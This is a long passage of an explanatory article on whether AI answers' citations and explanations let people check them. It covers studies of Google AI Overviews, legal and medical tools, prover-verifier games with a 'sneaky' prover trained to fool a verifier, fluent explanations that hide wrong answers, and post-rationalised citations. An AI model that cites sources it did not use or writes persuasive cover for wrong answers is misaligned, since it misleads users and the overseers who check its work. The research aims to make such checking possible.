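With only 158 questions, some of the change could be due to chance. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the fall in full support is about 3 to 25 points. The interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 11, though the larger runs make it likely that accuracy did improve. The 158 questions are under 4% of SimpleQA and include only those for which Google produced an overview with traceable links both times. Google can also give different answers to the same question seconds apart, so a single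 pair of overviews may differ by chance.

Longer overviews are also less likely to be fully supported. Suppose each claim has an 80% chance of being supported by the sources, independently of the others. An overview with three claims will then be fully supported 51% of the time, and one with four claims 41% of the time. One extra claim in Gemini 3's typical overview could therefore explain most of the observed fall, even if no individual claim became less reliable. Webb gives the number of claims only for Gemini 3, so this explanation can't be ruled out. Webb suggests instead that models that reason at length before answering may hallucinate more, but the study did not test this.

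### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect reference answers and does not resemble what people search for. Google also objected that Oumi used one AI to grade another, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). The Decoder adds that OpenAI selected SimpleQA questions that at least one model had got wrong, and intended them for models without internet access.

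The objections to SimpleQA mainly concern the accuracy figures. Overviews probably do better on everyday questions than on trivia chosen to be hard for models, and some answers marked wrong may have been right. But Oumi used the same questions in both runs, so wrong reference answers could hardly explain why support fell between the runs. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three points of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. This reasonably answers the complaint about wrong reference answers, but not the complaint that the questions are unusual, since the corrected version has the same kind of question.

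The objection to the judge applies directly to the support figures. Oumi checked HallOumi's verdicts by hand on 25 accurate overviews and reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Even if the 3% were supported claims that HallOumi had wrongly flagged, only about 9% of overviews with three supported claims would contain a wrong flag, far too few to account for the 842 in the February run. However, a sample of 25 overviews is too small to rule out a noticeably higher error rate.

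Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. Webb's post advertises the company's platform for building models like HallOumi, and a high rate of unsupported claims makes software that detects them more attractive. Oumi had not released HallOumi++ when Webb published the post in April 2026, so outsiders could not repeat the grading with the same tool.

The most important limit is that nobody outside Google knows what text Gemini received. Oumi assumed that Gemini saw the linked fragments and each page's title and address. Gemini may also have read the rest of each page, or pages that Google never listed. So "unsupported" in this study means that the linked fragment doesn't back the claim. Gemini could have taken the claim from further down the same page, where a patient reader might also find it.

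### The finding that one claim in nine lacks support

A later study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, found far fewer unsupported claims in the same product. About one factual claim in nine lacked support, according to Petrova's report for the website PsyPost, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (2 November 2026). The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and obtained 7,583 overviews. They then used the model Grok 4.1 to split the text into claims and compare 98,020 of them with the cited pages.

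The judge found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the claim, as when an overview stated that the ticket site AXS was selling tickets for the Coachella festival. For another 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while its source said the mission looped around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

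| | Oumi, February 2026 run | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trivia from SimpleQA | Trending searches, just over half on sport |
| Text given to the judge | Linked fragments | Linked fragments and full cited pages, except social media |
| Claims per overview | About 3 | About 13 |
| Claims without support | 33% | 11% |
| Overviews with every claim supported | 39%, counting correct ones only | 41.9% |

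The most obvious reason for the gap between 33% and 11% is the amount of text given to the judge. A judge that reads the whole page can find support outside the linked fragment. The questions probably matter too, since more pages cover a trending match or film than an obscure fact. The two studies also used different judges and divided the text into claims differently. No one has run both methods on the same overviews, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

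The shares of fully supported overviews are almost the same, even though the rates of unsupported claims differ threefold. Overviews in the later study had about four times as many claims, which gave each one more chances to include an unsupported claim. In that study, one claim in nine was unsupported and fewer than half of overviews were fully supported. The second figure sounds much worse, but both describe the same results.

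Xu and colleagues treat the 11% rate of unsupported claims as an upper bound, partly because they could not collect the text of posts on sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, which Google sometimes cites. If those posts supported every claim that might have come from them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed before the researchers captured the cited pages, which is largely why the judge found support for only 48% of claims in the climate category, compared with 94.8% in health. The judge's verdicts matched human labels in 98 of 100 cases checked by hand.

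WashU's announcement (2026) calls the 11% an "error rate", but the researchers didn't test whether the claims were true. The study therefore can't show whether accurate overviews have better or worse citations. It does cast doubt on whether citing more credible websites would help, because expert and public ratings of the cited sites' credibility had almost no correlation (0.045) with how well the sites supported the overview's claims.

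### Accuracy and evidence across many models

Comparing many models on the same questions can show whether the most accurate ones tend to cite badly. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents averaging about 41 pages. The models received images of the pages and had to return, with each answer, the coordinates of a box around the evidence, such as a paragraph or a table.

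An LLM judge scored the correctness of each answer and how well the boxed evidence supported the answer, each from 0 to 5. The study reports the average scores on a scale of 100 and the share of questions on which a model passed for both answer and evidence. To pass, a model had to score at least 4 for its answer and either score at least 4 for its evidence or locate at least 60% of the essential passages.

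| Model | Average answer score | Average evidence score | Questions passed on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 83.6 | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 25.0 | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 59.8 | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 56.6 | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 14.7 | 7.5% |

GPT-5.4's 87.1 is an average score and its 59.0 is a share of questions, so the 28-point difference is not the share of questions on which it gave a right answer with the wrong evidence. If the judge gave whole-number scores, an average of 87.1 could mean that anywhere from 68% to 100% of the answers scored at least 4. GPT-5.4 could then have given a right answer with the wrong evidence on anywhere from 9% to 41% of the questions.

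Ma and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Citing the wrong page or element accounted for 35% to 52% of failures across models, badly drawn boxes for at most 5%, and wrong answers for the rest. If GPT-5.4 is within the 35% to 52% range, it gave the right answer but cited the wrong evidence on roughly 14% to 21% of the questions.

An answer score can reveal little about a model's citations. The top three models in the table are within 1.2 points of each other on answers, yet one of them passed on both counts more than four times as often as another. Across all 20 models, however, those with better answers tended to have better evidence. The published averages for the two have a rank correlation of about 0.55, which doesn't suggest a general trade-off. The newer GPT-5.4 also beat GPT-5.2 on both measures, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is the reverse of what Oumi found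 when Google changed models.

Four Qwen models also answered better when the researchers gave them only the pages that contained the evidence, with scores rising by 2.0 to 5.3 points. On questions with several documents, giving them only the relevant document raised scores by 5.0 to 13.4 points. Finding the right passage evidently helps a model answer correctly, although the experiment didn't test whether requiring a citation would help it find the passage.

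Some of the gap between models may come from the format. In one of the study's examples, a Qwen model answered correctly but drew boxes around blank or incomplete areas. It may have had trouble reporting coordinates, and might have done better if asked to quote the passage. Models such as Gemini 3 Flash also helped select the evidence and write the questions, which could have favoured other Gemini models. Neither problem would easily explain the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

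### How often systems cite

Some comparisons count citations without checking whether the cited sources support the answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six chatbots news questions and told them to cite sources. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but ranked third in accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 ranked second in citation rate, at 97.8%, and fifth in accuracy, at 85.0%.

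The rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. With only six systems, a correlation would have to be close to 0.9 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. Frequent citations are still not a reliable sign of accuracy, since GPT-5 ranked much lower on one measure than on the other. Across languages and regions, there was some sign that the two are related, since Hindi questions had the lowest citation rate and also lower accuracy. The researchers suspect that the search found too little relevant material in Hindi, which would lower both.

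Deep research agents that cite more seem to cite less reliably. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), OpenAI's models completed every task and produced the most citations, but only 39% to 59% of these passed a fact check. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to complete some tasks, but 77% of its citations passed. The study describes this as a trade-off between thoroughness and reliability and suggests that models mix up facts when they draw on many passages. However, it compared different companies' products and did not vary how many sources a single model cited. It also measured the quality of the citations, so a completed task does not necessarily mean a correct answer.

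*Verified Misguidance* analyzed 761,495 citations from ten models with web search and found that the models that represented their sources most faithfully tended to choose less suitable ones. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official sources and had the lowest rate of unsuitable sources, 8.0%. Anthropic's models took about 12% from official sources and 32% to 35% from blogs, and more than 30% of their sources were unsuitable. Models that shared a search provider had similar results, so the provider may explain more of this pattern than the models do.

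### Legal research tools

The difference matters to lawyers because courts expect a filing to cite real and relevant authorities even when its conclusion is right. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search legal databases before answering. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the queries, less often than GPT-4 did without such a database. The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so its main figures don't separate accuracy from citation support. The products have also changed since the study.

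*VLAIR* (2025), a report by Vals, a company that evaluates AI products, scored accuracy and source quality separately. It tested ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on about 200 questions about US law. Several law firms supplied the questions, model answers and expected citations. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had written them. At least two people scored each response from 0 to 3 on both accuracy and "authoritativeness", which covers the relevance, validity and strength of its sources.

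The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but were 6 points ahead on average for authoritativeness. Vals attributes this lead to the products' databases of legal sources, which is plausible, but the products also differ in their models and instructions. ChatGPT scored higher on authoritativeness only in the category of questions that needed the latest information. It searches the open web by default, whereas legal products often search only their own collections.

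A question about state laws on hospital financial assistance shows how the two scores can differ. ChatGPT correctly named two of the three states with a uniform application form, but it cited an article instead of the laws themselves. The legal products gave worse answers, and some failed to find any of the laws. A lawyer could have used ChatGPT's answer as a lead, but would have had to find the statutes before relying on it.

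The six-point lead is limited evidence about citation support. Graders gave full marks only if a response included the citations that the law firms expected, so a response could lose a point for citing a lower court whose decision fully supported it. The lead is also modest for a comparison of only four products, one general and three legal. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, which may have removed weaker results, and at least one participant is a Vals customer.

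Even so, the results are good evidence that a system can match another on accuracy while offering different sources. They show no sign of a trade-off, since Counsel Stack scored highest on both measures. Vals collected the responses in July 2025, before the legal products in the study had added deep research features like those OpenAI had just released, so the ranking may well have changed.

### Medical tools

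A 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine* found that general models outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that answer clinicians' questions from medical sources. The general models had search enabled, so they could also look up documents. The result therefore doesn't show that models without sources are more accurate than tools that cite them.

The researchers did not assess the quality of the citations. A specialised tool may have given a less accurate answer but cited sources that made it easier to check, or its sources may have been no better than the general models'. Peer reviewers objected that the researchers had not queried the systems on equal terms. Differences in how each system receives a question can affect its score, so they may explain some of the gap in accuracy.

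*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a separate study of biomedical citations, suggests that readers can infer little about the rest of an answer from a single bad citation. It gave AI agents research questions that scientists have not yet settled, so it had no reference answers for measuring accuracy. Across 879 answers, it found no clear association between having a citation that led to the wrong paper and meeting a requirement to ground claims in evidence (risk ratio 1.07, 95% interval 0.88 to 1.31, where 1 means no difference). Among the answers that met the requirement and contained a wrong paper, 73% also cited a paper that did support them. A clinician who opened only one link could easily judge such an answer too favorably or too harshly.

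### The case for a trade-off

Only Oumi's matched comparison shows a product becoming more accurate while its cited sources support its answers less well. A trade-off could produce this pattern, but so could longer overviews or a change in how Google selects fragments. The CiteVQA results are evidence against the idea that better models generally cite worse, as is the Vals report on a smaller scale. The evidence so far fits better with accuracy and source support varying separately, and often improving together when a system finds the right material.

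The most useful experiment would replace one model with another while keeping the questions, retrieved documents and answer length the same. Graders would then score the claim that answers the question separately from any extra detail. If support for that claim fell as accuracy rose, the trade-off would be real. Google could run this test on its own product, since it knows which text Gemini receives. Outside researchers could run it now with open models and a fixed set of documents, although the result might not hold for a commercial search engine.

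## What it costs to train answers that can be checked

Researchers who train their own model can vary what the training rewards, while holding most other things fixed, to test whether accuracy and checkability trade off. The main experiments of this kind use school mathematics, where every problem has a known answer and the reader checks a worked solution instead of a cited page.

### Rewarding only the final answer

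In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores each one, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader checks only the final answer, two solutions that end in "45" get the same score, even if one takes three clear lines and the other fills a page with repetition. The written steps affect the score only by helping the model reach the right answer, so training reinforces any habit of writing that raises the success rate, whether or not a person can follow it.

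Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on grade-school word problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem several times. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer. This happened even though the training included a small penalty for departing from the starting model's way of writing.

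People given 45 seconds per solution judged the trained model's solutions less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful. OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors.

### How a prover-verifier game works

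A *prover-verifier game* adds a second model to training. The *prover* is a strong model that writes solutions, and the *verifier* is a much weaker model that scores how likely each solution is to be right. Anil and colleagues proposed the idea in 2021 for yes-or-no questions, and Kirchner and colleagues adapted it to worked solutions. The verifier stands in for a person who could not solve the problem alone.

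The game is designed to produce two properties, which real models only approximate. *Completeness* means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover trained to deceive it. Without soundness, a prover could raise its score by learning whatever phrasing the verifier tends to accept.

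One prover plays two roles, and its prompt tells it which. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that do. The researchers split the problems in half, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same ones. Each round then ran as follows:

1. The verifier trained on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, learning to score the correct ones higher.
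2. The prover wrote solutions in both roles, and training rewarded it according to the verifier's scores and the correctness of its answers.
3. The round ended when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
4. The new solutions joined the verifier's training mixture, so that the same trick would be less likely to work again. Both models went back to their original weights for the next round.

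The reward that worked best starts by subtracting the average verifier score for a batch from each solution's score. A solution that is not above average gets −1, whatever its answer. An above-average solution gets its adjusted score as a reward if its answer suits the role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. For four imaginary solutions to one problem, the rewards would be:

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
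|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Incorrect but plausible | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct but garbled | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect and garbled | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Ordinary training would give the correct but garbled solution full reward, but here the helpful prover gets no reward for a correct answer unless the verifier rates it as correct.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the role first and gave the same low score to every answer that didn't fit the role, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, which let the verifier identify which role had written an answer instead of checking the mathematics.

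### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They recruited 75 raters and collected 15,983 judgements, again with 45 seconds per solution. Each rater saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so a rater who accepted everything would have scored 50%.

Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the raters judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. But the prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. This shortfall is called the *legibility tax*, a term from a 2022 post by Jan Leike, one of the paper's co-authors.

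OpenAI reports that training with the game raised accuracy half as much as rewarding correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with correctness alone. These figures would mean that the model started at about 40% accuracy and that the legibility tax was about 20 percentage points.

The method's results depended on the size of the verifier. They were similar when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth as much, training with the method became unstable, and the prover was weak and hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

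The improvement in the raters' judgements is the most valuable result, because nobody had trained the models on human opinions of clarity. The evidence on deception is weaker. Raters seemed to find the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot in later rounds, but this comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the earlier rounds first and may have tired or changed their habits by the later ones.

The size of the tax is also uncertain outside this experiment, which used one set of fairly easy problems. Readers given ten minutes might also follow solutions that they couldn't follow in 45 seconds. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated the tax, because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. Pressure to write clearly could therefore interfere with the solving.

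### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn rough working into a readable justification, and Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a *solver*, the small open model Llama 2 7B, for correct answers alone, and then left it unchanged. A *translator* read the problem and the solver's working and wrote a new solution that was supposed to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which also received the true answer, wrote convincing solutions that ended in a wrong one. The verifier was a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B. The two translators together maximise

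R = ½ · E[ r(v(x, t), k) + r(v(x, t′), w) ]

where E is the average over problems, x is a problem, t and t′ are the honest and sneaky translations, and v is the verifier's score. The value of k is 1 if t keeps the solver's answer and 0 otherwise, and w is 1 if t′ ends in a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The reward r always favours a translation that meets its condition over one that doesn't. Among those that meet it, a higher verifier score earns more. The older game required the helpful prover's answer to be correct, whereas this one only requires it to match the solver's.

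Kim and Lee analyze a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translators respond as well as possible. They prove that at any equilibrium, the translators keep every answer, and the verifier accepts every correct translation and rejects every incorrect solution. The proof assumes ideal players, so it doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

On 1,024 test problems, the translations kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time:

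| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's rerun of the older game | 22.3% |

The tax almost vanished, but preserving accuracy is easy when the second model only has to copy a number. The 22.3% figure probably exaggerates the older method's tax, because Kim and Lee used much weaker models than OpenAI had and changed several training details. They also acknowledge that this tax may come largely from the prover having no space to work before it writes its proof, in which case removing it might not require a separate translator.

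Kim and Lee ran no human study, so it is unknown whether the translations are easier to check. One of their examples suggests they may not be. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the honest translator gave the 42 and the 126, then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gave the same two steps but answered 126. A reader has to supply the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

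When the solver is wrong, the translator must keep the solver's answer, and the objective rewards it for making that answer convincing. In the actual training, Kim and Lee penalised convincing translations of wrong answers, but they set a flat penalty of 2 for any translation with a below-average score. With four attempts per problem, an above-average translation could never lose that much, so the translator still had little incentive to expose the solver's mistake.

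Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends in the same answer as the solver's working. This is much weaker than faithfulness to the solver's reasoning. The translator is prompted to follow that reasoning, but its reward depends only on the final answer. If a solver reached 168 through two errors that cancelled out, the translator could write a correct derivation and still receive the full reward.

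The result would be a post-rationalisation, but it would be good enough for someone who needs the number of books, because the derivation establishes the answer however the solver reached it. It would mislead a developer who took it as a record of the solver's method and expected that method to work on the next problem. Kirchner and colleagues saw a possible advantage in separating the two texts, since rewarding a model for how its working looks might also teach it to hide what it is doing. Whether a model's reasoning text reflects its computation is a separate question.

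### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A readable solution helps a checker only if it makes correct and incorrect answers easier to tell apart. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured this in finished models. A rater first judges whether an answer is right after seeing only the question and the answer, and then a rater judges it with the model's explanation as well. The first judgement sorts the answers into four groups, and the *balanced verifiability score* is the average of the raters' success with the explanation in each group:

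| Answer | Judgement without the explanation | Success with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Accepted, wrongly | Share now rejected (a) |
| Incorrect | Rejected, rightly | Share still rejected (b) |
| Correct | Rejected, wrongly | Share now accepted (c) |
| Correct | Accepted, rightly | Share still accepted (d) |

Balanced verifiability = (a + b + c + d) / 4

Equal weights keep a model's accuracy from inflating the score. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time, but will score 0 on a and b and 1 on c and d, so the balanced score is 0.5, the same as guessing.

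The study compared three open models with seven or eight billion weights (Llama 3.1, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2) and four much larger ones (Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4). Each answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH500 test school and competition mathematics, MMLU and MMLU-Pro test academic knowledge, and TruthfulQA contains questions that tend to draw confident false answers. Three small commercial models acted as raters. These are the results for GSM8K:

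| Model | Accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Incorrect answers first accepted, now rejected (a) | Incorrect answers first rejected, still rejected (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 0.469 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 0.595 | 0.764 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 0.506 | 0.768 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 0.071 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 0.073 | 0.263 |
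| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 0.223 | 0.429 |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 0.157 | 0.355 |

All seven models scored above 0.88 on both groups of correct answers, so nearly all of the difference is in the incorrect ones. When raters had rightly rejected an answer from DeepSeek-V3, they kept only 26% of those rejections after reading its explanation.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences makes a model's explanations more fluent, even for wrong answers, and so removes the clumsy passages that would have alerted a reader. They tested this by following Tulu 3.1 through its training. On GSM8K, raters rejected 72% of the incorrect answers in group a before preference training and 60% after it. Over all of its later training, though, Tulu's balanced score rose on all four benchmarks reported, from 0.74 to 0.84 on GSM8K, mostly because its explanations of correct answers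 improved. Further training can evidently make explanations more useful overall while making mistakes harder to catch.

Strong models may also make different mistakes. Qwen3 was wrong on about 2% of GSM8K, equivalent to four or five questions, and these may be unusually hard or have faulty reference answers. MMLU is better evidence because there were more errors to examine. DeepSeek-V3 was wrong on about a sixth of it. Of the wrong answers that raters had first accepted, they caught only 5% with the explanation, against 48% for OLMo 2. Llama 4 Maverick is one exception to the pattern, with the best balanced score on MATH500, 0.833, and an accuracy of 90%.

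The set-up probably exaggerates how persuasive the explanations were. Raters could write notes before judging an answer without an explanation, but had to respond at once when they saw one. Zhu and colleagues chose this set-up because its verdicts agreed best with those of 19 students who judged 40 mathematics answers, though the agreement was only moderate, with kappas of about 0.5. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. The comparison between models is better supported than the claim that explanations lead people to abandon correct verdicts.

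Rewriting the explanations in a different style did not reliably help. On GSM8K, numbered steps, formal prose and simpler wording all lowered the balanced score for each of the three small models, and simpler wording lowered it most, by 0.06 to 0.08. The translator approach may have the same problem, since Kim and Lee's translations also became shorter during training. But they trained their translator against a verifier, unlike the plain rewrites, so it might do better with people.

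Adding information improved scores. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with several alternative attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to flag disagreements, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. The same procedure failed on factual questions, where scores rose consistently only when a stronger model checked each claim and the rewrite marked those the stronger model had judged false or uncheckable.

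### When the answer carries a certificate

In mathematics, an author can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every definition and step is explicit, and a computer can then check that each step follows from the ones before it. A proof that passes this check certifies the theorem, regardless of how persuasively it is explained or whether the model found it through careful reasoning or a lucky search.

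OpenAI has published results both with and without such certificates. In August 2026 it released ten results on long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reports that all ten had complete Lean proofs. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, but the files contained no such placeholders.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. For the rest, readers have to follow the written argument or trust the model's record, which is hard to judge because the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and OpenAI had not published the failures.

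A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised fourteen more, in some cases repairing proofs. A human referee can miss a sign error deep in a long manuscript, but a proof that contains one would fail Lean's check. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

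Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to prove correct or repairable but worried about serious errors among those without a Lean check. Some of the texts are also hard to read, and one specialist could not understand a manuscript on one of his favourite problems. With a Lean proof, he could at least have known that the theorem was true. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. These might help mathematicians understand the ideas, though they can accept a Lean-checked theorem without them.

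The certificate covers only the formal statement in the Lean file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, and Lean doesn't check the accompanying prose or whether the theorem is new or important. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, someone would still need to check the paper's argument, even though the certificate establishes the result.

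### Why most factual answers have no certificate

A Lean proof can be complete because everything it depends on is in the file or in a library of earlier proofs. "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" can't be proved from definitions, because it depends on a political arrangement that could have been different and might change. A programmer could add the sentence to a Lean file as an assumption, and Lean would accept whatever followed from it, but it would do the same if the assumption falsely named Entebbe as the capital.

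Many factual answers contain a part that a machine can check. In the George Harrison example, a program could confirm the subtraction that makes him 25 when his album came out, but not the two dates. Similarly, when a model totals the figures in a company's accounts or counts the patients in a trial, anyone can repeat the calculation, but the result is accurate only if people recorded the data correctly.

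This is probably why comparing several attempts helped Zhu and colleagues with mathematics and not with facts. If a model makes a mistake in a calculation, another attempt will often give a different result, but a model that has learned a wrong date can repeat it in every attempt, with an explanation that is consistent with it. For factual questions, they used a stronger model to check each claim. This brings in outside information, but the stronger model can also make mistakes, so it cannot certify an answer as a Lean check can.

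A citation is the nearest substitute that most answers can offer, but it leaves the reader to decide whether to believe the document.

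## Testing whether the cited source shaped the answer

Someone who controls the documents given to a model can test how the model uses them without examining its internals. They can change a document, ask the question again and compare the answers and citations. If the model took the answer "Kampala" from a document, deleting that document should usually make that answer less likely. Adding an irrelevant document should not change the citations.

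Wallat and colleagues set two necessary conditions for a faithful citation. If the relevant information in a cited document changes, the model should either change its statement or reach it another way. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should also stay the same. They tested only the second condition because they thought the first required more knowledge of a model's internals than current methods provide.

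### Planting a phrase in another document

The experiment used Command-R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The 1,444 questions came from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real user queries that Wikipedia can answer. For each question, a search program found 30 short Wikipedia passages, a second program reranked them, and the model received the top five. Following Cohere's template, the model predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, then wrote an answer without citations and a version with them. It attached citations to phrases that were typically about four tokens (words or parts of words) long, and cited three passages per phrase on average.

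The researchers then copied a cited phrase into a document that the model had not cited for it. For example, when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited documents 1 and 2. The researchers added the name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and gave the model that passage as an extra document. The model gave the same answer but now also cited the Nixon passage.

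They did this with three kinds of document:

| Document that received the phrase | Trials | Model repeated the phrase | Model cited the planted document for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited by the model for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages leave out trials in which the new answer no longer contained the phrase, because those had no matching citation to compare. In the remaining trials, a citation to the planted document counted as unfaithful.

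The "up to 57%" in the paper's abstract is therefore 273 out of 476. It applies to trials in which the researchers planted a phrase in a relevant but uncited document and the model repeated it. Out of all 702 trials with a phrase planted in such a document, the figure would be 39%. The abstract describes the 57% as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as a finding about citations in current RAG systems. But the experiment didn't measure how many of Command-R+'s ordinary citations were unfaithful, and it covered only one model and one dataset. The paper's conclusion more accurately refers to 57% of "such insertions".

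### What a citation to a planted document proves

The Nixon passage contains nothing about who played Apollo Creed, so it doesn't support the answer. The model most likely cited it because it contained the name given in the answer. If so, at least that citation is post-rationalised. But this reveals little about whether the citations to documents 1 and 2 are faithful. The model could have taken the name from one of them and then cited every passage that contained it. In that case, the original citations would be faithful and only the new one would be wrong. Wallat and colleagues are mainly concerned with answers that come from parametric memory, and the experiment can't show that this one did.

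The planted phrase might also have influenced the answer by acting as a hint. To check, the researchers gave the model only the planted document. In the relevant-but-uncited group, it produced the phrase in 57 of the 273 cases, compared with 111 when it received all the documents it had originally cited. They concluded that most planted documents did not contain the claim, which seems right. In the 57 cases, the model may have known the answer, taken the hint or found the claim elsewhere in the document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a 2024 preprint by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, had reported the same rates without this check.

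The type of document also matters. A passage about the *Rocky* films that ends with "Carl Weathers" looks more like evidence than a speech by Nixon does, and a hurried person might cite it, so some of the 57% could come from misreading a relevant document. The smaller figure of 12%, for unrelated documents, is better evidence of citation by word matching.

### Adding a control

Wallat and colleagues did not run the same contexts without the planted phrase. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* added this control and defined the attributable rate as

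P(model cites the document | phrase planted) − P(model cites the document | phrase absent)

The study used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and required exactly one citation per sentence. In one trial, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article was still available.

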